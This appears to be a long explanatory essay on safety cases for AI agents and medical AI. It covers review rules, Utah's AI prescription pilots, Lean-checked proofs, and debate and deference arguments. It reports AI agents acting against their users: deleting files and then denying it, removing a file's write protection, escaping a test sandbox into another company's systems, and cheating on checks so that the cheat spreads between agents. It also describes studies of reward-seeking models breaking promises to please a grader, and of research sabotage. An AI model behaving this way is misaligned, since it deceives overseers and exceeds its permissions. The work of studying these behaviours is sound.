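READY, the method that Chatrath and colleagues use to test an agent together with its human reviewers, also takes account of how many cases people have to review and how much everything costs. The developer picks the cheapest review rule that appears to meet a reliability target. When people review finished work, the calculation is:

reliability = share accepted × success rate on those + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

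In an audit of patient records, GPT-5.4 working alone was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. If running either agent costs £1 a case and each review costs £20, the total is £8.84 a case for GPT-5.4 and £6.92 for Sonnet 5.

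These results assume that reviewers succeed in 90% of the cases they receive. None of the 16 systems reached 76% when working alone on the cases that the researchers used to set the review rules. If Sonnet 5 kept its rule but nobody handled the cases it passed on, it would complete only about 59% of all cases correctly. A developer without reviewers can use the formula by replacing the reviewers' success rate with the share of unreviewed cases that turn out well.

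READY needs two additions for agents that take consequential actions. The first is a separate limit on severe failures for any agent that can do something like delete a database. READY makes this limit optional and otherwise counts all failures equally. The second is a new run of the task for each review rule. The researchers could test many rules on the same saved results because each audit was finished before anyone reviewed it, but when a reviewer interrupts an agent halfway through a task, the agent's later actions change.

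### Incidents and near misses

Anthropic's August account describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. One agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Another tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. A third was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. Each of these would count the same as a deleted branch in a miss rate, although the first could have done far more damage.

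*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects users' reports of agents that ignored written rules. One agent deleted the specification it was working from and then claimed to know nothing about it. Another saved changes to a project's history despite a rule against it, and made up a justification when the user objected. In an example from *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an agent found that a file was read-only, removed the protection and edited it. It then continued through five more files without telling the user what it had done.

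Such reports can't show how often agents misbehave, and the users' complaints give only one side. But the reports are a good reason not to rely on agents' own summaries when counting incidents.

In a more serious incident, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newsletter writer baronca, in *AI*, relays OpenAI's explanation that the agents were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and intended the environment to be isolated. The conditions were unusual, but the isolation failed when the agents tried to get past it, and many safety cases for agents would depend on a similar claim of isolation.

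### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that share their work can share ways to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. One discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved conjecture became trivially true. The checker accepted the proof, and the platform automatically added it to a shared library, where other agents found it while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

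It is hard to tell from such incidents whether agents learn to cheat from one another or would have cheated anyway. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that seems to have spread among agents, but notes that probably only agents already looking for ways to cheat found the message board involved.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this directly in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. These results, from several of the experiments, are for one OpenAI model:

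| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

With no example to follow, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

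In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and showed each agent the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept that share to 12%. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one.

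The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The experiments may exaggerate the problem, because no agent could pass all the tests honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The AI reviewer's result matters most for agents that supervise each other. The reviewer caught more than 99% of cheats, approving 1 of 172. But the usual calculation of the residual error rate assumes that the agents' own error rate is fixed, when seeing rejected cheats may raise it. If the share of agents that cheat rises from 7% to 34%, the cheats that get past this reviewer rise from about 4 to about 20 per 10,000 submissions. A developer who wants credit for an AI supervisor therefore has to measure errors across the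 whole group, while the supervisor is running and the agents are sharing what they normally share.

Limiting what agents share with each other may reduce cheating. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Claude Code shares more than notes. If its classifier flags the work of an agent that another agent started, Claude Code adds a warning but still passes on the results.

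Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record is another obvious step, but Vaid leaves it to future research, so a developer would need to test it before relying on it.

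## How can errors be found after release if nobody checks each output?

Vaid could count the agents that cheated because every problem contained a test that Vaid knew to be faulty. A system in ordinary use has no such built-in check. The eye clinic's limit is 3 missed patients per 1,000, but if nobody looks for missed patients, the clinic can exceed that limit for years without recording an error.

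### Ways to look for hidden errors

The clinic could find errors by waiting to see which patients lose their sight. This requires no expert on the day of the screening, but the developer may have replaced the software several times before the damage appears. The count of errors will also be too low, because some patients move away and others never see a doctor who could connect their blindness to an old screening photograph.

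Incident reports arrive sooner, but they over-represent errors that people notice. A patient sent to hospital needlessly may complain, while one wrongly given the all-clear has no reason to. If the software seriously harms ten patients and each harm has a one in ten chance of being reported, there is a 35% chance that nobody reports any of them.

Drift monitoring tracks changes in the system's inputs and outputs. It can't find an error present since release, and it can miss a serious new one. If the software began missing 10 of the 20 people with the disease in every 1,000 patients, instead of 2, referrals would fall from about 67 to about 59. Chance alone often moves the figure by 8, so the drop would look like normal monthly variation.

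Planting test cases with known answers can reveal errors. Every morning, the clinic could run 50 old photographs through the software and compare its outputs with the specialists' diagnoses. This would quickly reveal a faulty update, but not a dirty camera lens, because the old photographs never pass through the lens. Photographing a few volunteers with known disease would test the camera and the nurse as well. Either way, the software will look more accurate than it is if the planted cases are easier than real ones, or if the developer has tuned the software on them.

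In a remote audit, a specialist reads a sample of the clinic's photographs. She should read them without seeing the software's results, which could influence her. She can't see disease that a blurred photograph hides, so she and the software may both miss it.

The best evidence of errors comes from fully examining a random sample of patients, including those the software cleared. Even this method can undercount errors if the sickest patients are the least able to come back for the examination.

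### How many cleared patients must the clinic re-examine?

Suppose 1% of the patients the software clears have the disease, which means that it misses about half of everyone who has it. A visiting specialist re-examines n cleared patients, chosen at random. Her chance of finding at least one missed patient is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Cleared patients re-examined | Chance of finding at least one who was missed |
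|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 299 | 95% |

If her examination detects only 80% of the disease, she needs about 373 patients instead of 299.

Finding one missed patient doesn't prove that the clinic has exceeded its limit. If only 0.3% of cleared patients had the disease, which is roughly what the limit allows, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them 59% of the time. To distinguish a disease rate of 1% from one of 0.3% with a 5% chance of error either way, the specialist has to re-examine about 1,320 people and raise the alarm if 8 or more have the disease.

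At 110 examinations a month, this takes a year. In that time, a clinic that clears 933 patients a month would send home more than 100 people with the disease. Even if the software stopped detecting disease altogether, only about 2% of cleared patients would have it. The specialist would typically need about 400 examinations, or nearly four months, to find eight of them. The planted photographs would reveal a failure this large on the first morning, so the clinic needs both methods.

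The specialist can find errors faster by concentrating on the patients for whom the software's confidence was lowest. Suppose it clears 10,000 people, including 1,000 borderline cases. If 6% of the borderline patients have the disease and 0.44% of the others do, the overall rate is still 1%, but examining 50 borderline patients gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. She must also examine some of the others to find errors made with high confidence. To estimate the overall rate, she has to weight the rate she finds in each group by the group's size.

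### Doctronic's prescription renewals

Utah's pilots show how regulators have tried to handle this problem through staged release, which withdraws human review step by step as evidence accumulates. The state's AI office, its licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

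1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI and how often pharmacists ask for a doctor's review, but it sets no pass marks. The last phase adds customer satisfaction and speed. None of these benchmarks measures harm to patients. Doctronic must separately report any harm it becomes aware of, and review clinical outcomes once a year.

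The Utah Department of Commerce said in its April reply to the medical board that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it can leave the first phase, but didn't say what number would count as consistent.

Utah set firmer conditions for Legion, a company whose AI renews psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI must agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first group and 9 in the second. Setting these thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to explain away a poor result. But an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would still have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage.

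Doctronic's results for its first five months come from its own doctors' reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For every 1,000 requests, the results work out like this:

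| AI's decision | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor didn't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overly cautious) |

A second doctor reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, leaving about 22 of the 720 that neither did. This higher figure is biased upward because the second doctor did not review the 655 renewals that the first had approved, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it.

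The two pilots may count agreement differently, but both 91% and 97% would fall short of Legion's first mark. The disagreements so far seem to have been fairly harmless. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said Doctronic had rated none of the reported disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team also found ways someone might deliberately abuse the system, though the office judged that its safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users.

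Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing and allows one extension of up to 12 more. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. If doctors check 100 of the 1,000 patients' cases and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. The bound falls to about 0.3% if they check all 1,000 and find none.

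### Why agreement with a doctor isn't the same as being right

An agreement rate depends on the reviewers as well as the AI. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 renewals that an AI approves are dangerous, and the reviewing doctors never object to a safe one:

| Share of dangerous renewals that doctors catch | Dangerous renewals nobody notices | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 98.2% |
| 60% | 8 | 98.8% |
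| 13.6% | 17 | 99.7% |

The AI is equally dangerous in all three rows, but the least attentive reviewers give it the best score, and only with them would it pass Legion's 99% mark. A company that wants to leave a stage quickly therefore has a reason to prefer reviewers who seldom object. The state could correct for this by planting some dangerous renewals among the real ones, stopping them before they reach a pharmacy, and counting how many the doctors catch.

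Doctronic's reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could miss anything it failed to ask about. A full health record might fill such gaps, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argued against requiring one.

The American College of Physicians also warned the medical board about automation bias. A better test would have a doctor interview a random sample of patients afresh, with laboratory results where they matter, and decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford Health Policy's summary of Mello's commentary, notes that the pilot had no plans for an independent evaluation, but the state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

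### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's AI starts new treatments instead of renewing existing ones. Its one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026. Adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their faces, and the AI chooses from a set of approved treatments that patients apply to the skin.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of the pilot. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review a weekly sample. The article gives no error rate that Nolla must meet to move from one stage to the next.

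If the reviews found no dangerous errors, these limits would hold with 95% confidence by the rule of three. The last column assumes the doctors notice only 60% of such errors.

| Stage | Patients | Error rate is below | If doctors catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval before release | 100 | 3% | 5% |
| Nolla, daily review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 1% |
| Doctronic, approval before release | 250 | 1.2% | 2% |
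| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

None of these stages is large enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the limit for the hypothetical prescription service. Nolla may not need a limit that strict, because a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart drug. But after 100 clean cases, the AI could still be making a dangerous error for 1 patient in 40. From then on, doctors would find such errors only after the AI had issued the prescription.

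As other evidence, Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases resemble Nolla's patients in Utah, and someone reliably established the right treatment for each, they are much stronger evidence than the first 100 patients.

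Some errors are also easier to find with acne, because patients check in weekly and those who aren't improving go to a clinician. But patients who give up on the app may stop checking in, and a patient can't necessarily tell whether a spot the AI treated as acne is something else.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves injured patients free to seek legal remedies, but Mello notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability for harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla forbids such disclaimers for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. It also provides for outside auditors vetted by the office to receive data that Nolla has de-identified.

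### Changes that should restart the count

A staged release produces evidence only about the version that doctors reviewed. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. This might help the 87 patients per 1,000 whom the AI sent to a doctor unnecessarily. But the AI would then approve cases it used to send to a doctor, and the doctors' agreement with its earlier approvals doesn't show that the new ones are correct.

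The state seems aware of the danger. In comments quoted by TechTarget, the AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs to its list once it has shown the system is safe. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the original received. To prevent this, the safety case could require newly eligible drugs and patients to start again at the first stage, while the rest of the service continues.

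### Indicators and triggers for a pause

A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold at which that claim comes into doubt. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, includes such indicators. The eye clinic might use these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses no more people than the limit allows | Disease among 110 cleared patients re-examined each month | 8 cases within a year |
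| The software still works as it did in the trial | Daily verdicts on 50 old photographs | Any right verdict becomes wrong |
| The photographs are as clear as the trial's | Share that the software can't grade | 8% in a month |
| Referred patients get care in time | Share whom the hospital sees within a month | Less than 90% |

The number of patients in the clinic's waiting room and their satisfaction wouldn't belong in this table, because neither would show that one of these claims is false.

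Live data can also show that an assumption is wrong when the software hasn't changed. If the hospital starts confirming disease in 36 referred patients per 1,000 instead of 18, and the software still finds 90% of cases, then the disease has become twice as common and the software is missing 4 people per 1,000, which is over the limit. The clinic would have to improve the software, lower its threshold for referral or get the limit changed openly.

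Not every crossed threshold justifies stopping the whole service. If the hospital falls behind, it needs more appointments, and switching off the software might leave more disease undiscovered. But if the software misjudges a photograph it used to judge correctly, automatic all-clears should stop the same day and stay off until someone finds the cause. A single serious harm should also trigger a pause if its cause could affect other patients.

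Missing data should count as a trigger too. If the specialist stops visiting, the number of missed patients she finds falls to zero, which looks like an improvement. The safety case should set a deadline for each measurement and require the service to be restricted if the measurement is late.

The operator also needs a fallback for when it pauses the AI. For Doctronic, the obvious fallback is to return to the first phase, in which a doctor approves each renewal. That works only if the company keeps enough doctors available after it no longer needs them every day. The eye clinic might have to refer its highest-risk patients and tell everyone else that they haven't had a valid screening.

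### Who can stop a system when local staff can't see it failing?

The clinic's nurse can stop using a broken camera, but she can't see that the software has begun to miss disease. The developer may see this in the test results but loses money if it suspends the service. Someone else therefore needs the evidence and the authority to act on it.

In Utah, these powers are divided. Pharmacists know which renewals came from Doctronic's AI and can refer any of them to a doctor, but they see individual prescriptions, not the overall error rate. The medical board has clinical expertise but only an advisory role. The AI office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but it relies heavily on Doctronic's monthly reports. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.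 In an ASCO AI in Oncology article on Nolla, the law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can't waive federal requirements, and asks whether Nolla's AI is a medical device that needs FDA review.

Monthly reports can be too slow for a fault that affects every copy of a system. The faulty dose in the hypothetical prescription service caused about 14 dangerous errors a day. If the fault began just after a report, about 400 patients could receive a dangerous prescription before the next report.

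It would be safer for the regulator and the company to receive the results of planted cases and audits at the same time, and for the affected service to be suspended automatically when the results cross an agreed threshold. Neither would then have to decide under pressure whether the evidence was bad enough to justify suspension. The company could still investigate the cause and propose a fix, but an outside reviewer would have to approve the restart.

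## Can a safety case cover outputs that no human could judge?

A regulator can plant test cases only if somebody knows the right answers. Specialists know which of the eye clinic's old photographs show disease, but nobody has an answer key for a new theorem, a plan for ten years of research or advice about the next half-century. The theorem is the easiest of these to check, because a computer can verify a proof that no person could.

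### Proofs that a small program can check

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, with a formal checker of the kind that could verify an insulin pump's software. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the language's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so it doesn't matter whether a careless or deceptive AI wrote them.

This can save people a great deal of reading. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines. Someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to get through it. The formal statement of the theorem takes four lines, which Asher (2026) reproduces in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

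On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published AI-generated results on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Anthropic had checked the proofs in Lean. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models found the main result, a theoretical quantum attack. The attack applies to the kind of lattice problem behind two American encryption standards.

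The first section's example of a cipher with a flaw that no cryptographer could find has also become less far-fetched. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and had been in the underlying mathematics all along. Experts' failure to break a cipher is therefore weaker evidence of its safety than it used to seem.

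A successful attack can be easier to check than a proof. Cryptography Engineering (2026) gives the example of an AI-discovered attack on a weaker version of a scheme called HAWK. The attack takes a few hours to run, and anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result, such as a faster attack on the AES cipher, is harder to confirm, and a Lean proof can help.

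### What the checker leaves open

A correct proof is of little use if the formal statement leaves out what matters, as with the insulin pump's dose limit. Suppose an AI designs a cipher and proves that no attacker can recover the key in fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. If the proof defines an attacker as someone who sees only one encrypted message, but real attackers see millions, the cipher may be useless even though the proof is correct. A theorem can also rest on an assumption that is never true, and any conclusion follows from such an assumption.

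Cryptography Engineering warns that Lean proofs are highly sensitive to how the theorem is worded. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) similarly warns that a formally correct proof doesn't establish that the Lean statements are equivalent to every claim in the lattice papers. Google DeepMind tells users of its *Formal Papers* collection that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

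Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that faithfully translating mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. One of their examples is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

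This matters less if the formal theorem is the right one, because Lean has then proved it by another route. A general impossibility result also doesn't stop a person from checking one short statement. The danger is to someone who relies on the written argument or on an intermediate result. Asher found that some intermediate results in the Fermat proof cover only the special curves that the proof needs, while the papers they come from are more general. A developer who reused one elsewhere could be relying on a narrower result than expected.

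The kernel can have faults too. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a past "soundness bug", the kind of fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. The post also explains that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before people rely on it, and that in many cases nobody has run them systematically.

The post's main example is a set of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which include some Lean code. OpenAI has had to retract three of them because of a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code. This is encouraging, but even if Lean made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that all three lacked it.

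Finally, a true theorem may not settle the practical question. The lattice attack is "asymptotic", meaning that the theorem describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose an old attack takes 2 to the power n/4 steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³:

| Problem size | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2²⁷⁴⁴ steps |

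The new attack is a great theoretical advance but is useless against a cipher of size 1,024. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers reports that the real attack currently needs vastly more computation against the American standards than the best earlier attacks. They expect it to improve, and recommend choosing the highest security level that each application can support. They could make these two judgements, which Lean couldn't have produced, because they understood the theorem, even though an AI had found it.

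### Deferring to an AI adviser

Suppose an AI company asks its most capable model for a plan to make the next model safe. Experts can check the plan's budget and references, but no program can check whether the plan will work. The experts can't check that either if the model's understanding of the problem is far beyond their own.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four arguments that a developer could make about an advanced AI:

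- Inability: it couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: it could do so if unrestricted, but existing restrictions prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause one, but it consistently behaves as intended.
- Deference: AI advisers judge that it is safe, and they are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI becomes more powerful. They compare deferring to AI advisers with the way regulators already rely on human experts. The argument for deference assumes that the advisers can judge safety at least as reliably as people can and that they consistently give their best judgement. Clymer and colleagues have in mind advisers that assess other AI systems, but a developer could make the same argument about a research plan.

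The first premise sets a low bar where people most need help. If human experts are right about such plans 55% of the time, an adviser that is right 60% of the time is more credible than they are. The company would have a reason to prefer the adviser's judgement to its own, but little reason to think the plan is safe.

Even that comparison is hard to make, because the company can score the adviser only on questions with known answers. Suppose it is right on 99% of those but on only 60% of the questions nobody can check. If a fifth of its work consists of uncheckable questions, its overall accuracy is about 91%, and testing it on more checkable questions would not reveal this. Old research problems whose answers emerged later make a better test than exam questions, provided that the adviser didn't learn the answers in training, but they still include only problems that people eventually solved.

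The second premise needs a trustworthiness argument of its own. Clymer and colleagues name two difficulties with such arguments: the AI may meet situations in use that differ from those in its tests, and rare inputs that never came up in testing may make it misbehave. They outline two possible solutions. One is to show that the AI isn't faking good behaviour while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. The other is to find out from its internal workings whether it believes its own actions are harmless. They say both will probably require fundamental research advances. If a second AI adviser vouched for the first, the safety case would still have to show that the second is trustworthy.

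### Making two AIs argue

Debate is meant to avoid taking any AI's word. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge (or a model that imitates one) decides which system won, and training rewards the winner. The judge doesn't have to understand the whole subject. If one debater claims that a research plan will work, the other attacks its weakest supporting claim, then the weakest support for that claim, until they reach a small question whose answer a person can look up, such as whether an experiment had 40 successes or 60.

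A real debate follows a single path through the possible arguments and counterarguments instead of examining them all. The hope is that good debaters choose the path that matters, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence of which moves were best.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance with false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. Debates about the agent's actions continue throughout, and the company keeps retraining the agent on the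 verdicts. The company uses the agent's paper only if it survives several further debates.

The safety case has four main claims:

| Claim | What it needs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can. | Evidence that the agent isn't avoiding winning arguments it would rather people didn't see | Nobody knows how to get robust evidence of this. |
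| An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong. | A proof that short debates give nearly the same answers as exhaustive ones, and judges without systematic biases | It is unclear whether small changes in the debaters' estimates would alter the answer, or how biased the judges are. |
| Its error rate stays low in use. | Frequent retraining on the results of continuing debates | This fails if one error can do great harm before retraining. |
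| That error rate can't lead to an unacceptable outcome. | A setting where serious harm takes many bad actions, and no coordination between runs | Subtle sabotage could build up over many papers. |

The second claim faces a problem called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might offer an argument of 10,000 steps with one false step that neither side can find. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues hope to solve this with a version of debate in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. When small changes in those estimates would change the result, the system gives no answer. That is safe in their setting, but the system would be of little use if it gave no answer to most research questions.

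The experiments they cite are less encouraging. Debate has helped judges when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, such as a passage of text, but so far it hasn't helped when the debaters had little or no extra information. This is a serious gap, because a judge who can't assess a research plan may have all the documents and be unable to understand them. Some good research judgement may also come from long experience that nobody can turn into a chain of arguments.

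The fourth claim depends on a simple calculation. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, a run will have 10 bad actions on average. If sabotage takes at least 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of having enough in one run is less than one in a million. If it takes only 5, the chance is about 97%. But an agent that chose when to act badly could do much more harm than independent errors would suggest, because an average error rate of 1% over 100 runs is consistent with 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Frequent retraining is supposed to prevent this, but it can work only if the debates expose the bad actions.

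The argument therefore covers deployments in which no small group of mistakes can do much damage. If a bad decision costs at most £1,000 and the developer retrains the agent after every 100 decisions, about £100,000 is at risk before retraining can help. A government that follows an AI's advice on a 50-year energy plan may make one decision worth billions and never get the chance to retrain the AI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say their sketch doesn't work for high stakes. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, and long-range advice nearly always involves them. Even for the research agent, they conclude that current techniques can't make the argument strong.

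Asher's study of the Fermat proof used a simpler process similar to debate. One AI agent compared the Lean code with the published papers, and a second challenged its report and looked for omissions, which led to corrections. But readers could also check each comparison themselves because Asher linked it to the numbered result and page in the paper, whereas a research plan gives them few such places to check.

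### Why a good score may prove little

Both arguments rely on training and testing to show that an AI is honest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a reason to doubt such evidence. The study examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training. In this kind of run, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model learns to produce whatever scores well.

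A model that aims to do what its developer intended behaves identically to one that aims to please the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents which said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents which said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a coding task.

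| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's behaviour differed by 16 percentage points between the two beliefs, and the late version's by 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in harmless choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little.

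The evidence comes from one training run of an older model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the copies in unintended ways. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in newer models. In Claude Opus 4.8, for example, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the instructions didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

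Suppose a company thinks its adviser is equally likely to be honest or a grader-pleaser, and an honest adviser passes each honesty test 99% of the time. If a grader-pleaser passes only half the time, five passes in a row raise the company's confidence that the adviser is honest from 50% to 97%. But if a grader-pleaser can detect that the tests reward honesty, it also passes 99% of the time, and the company's confidence stays at 50% however many tests the adviser passes. The rule of three has the same weakness, because 3,000 clean cases support a low error rate only in situations that the adviser treats as honesty tests.

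Learning to score well with graders is most damaging when nobody can judge the outputs. If a grader can't distinguish a good research plan from a persuasive one, a model that has learned to get high scores from that grader will write persuasive plans. Once the model is working where no grader can assess it, its past scores give little indication of what it will do.

Debate is less vulnerable to this problem than deference because it assumes the AI will pursue the reward, tries to make honesty the winning strategy, and keeps the judge in place after release. Under those conditions, a debater that only wants to please its grader could still behave well, but it becomes dangerous if the debates stop or the judges have a bias it can exploit. Deference lacks this protection because its second premise is that the adviser gives its best judgement even when nobody can tell.

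A developer could use Højmark and colleagues' method to show that the adviser behaves the same way whatever it believes about the grader, and include this as evidence in a safety case. But the researchers had to refine their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so if the adviser's behaviour doesn't change, it may simply not have adopted the new beliefs. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

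### The objection from safety engineering

Papers on safety cases for frontier AI justify the approach by its track record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, whose complaint about testing only finished models appears in the first section, argue more broadly that these papers can't rely on that record if they abandon the methods those industries use.

Some of their examples are stronger than others. They criticise one published template for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system for regulators to read alongside the safety case. Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. That history doesn't show that the proposal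 is bad, especially when developers have so much freedom to choose which doubts to address.

A more substantial criticism is that Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether, under such a definition, an AI with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard once it could foreseeably kill a certain number of people, or only if it is also scheming. A safety engineer would list the bad goal as a hazard from the start, try to remove it during development, reduce whatever risk remained, and record who accepted the rest.

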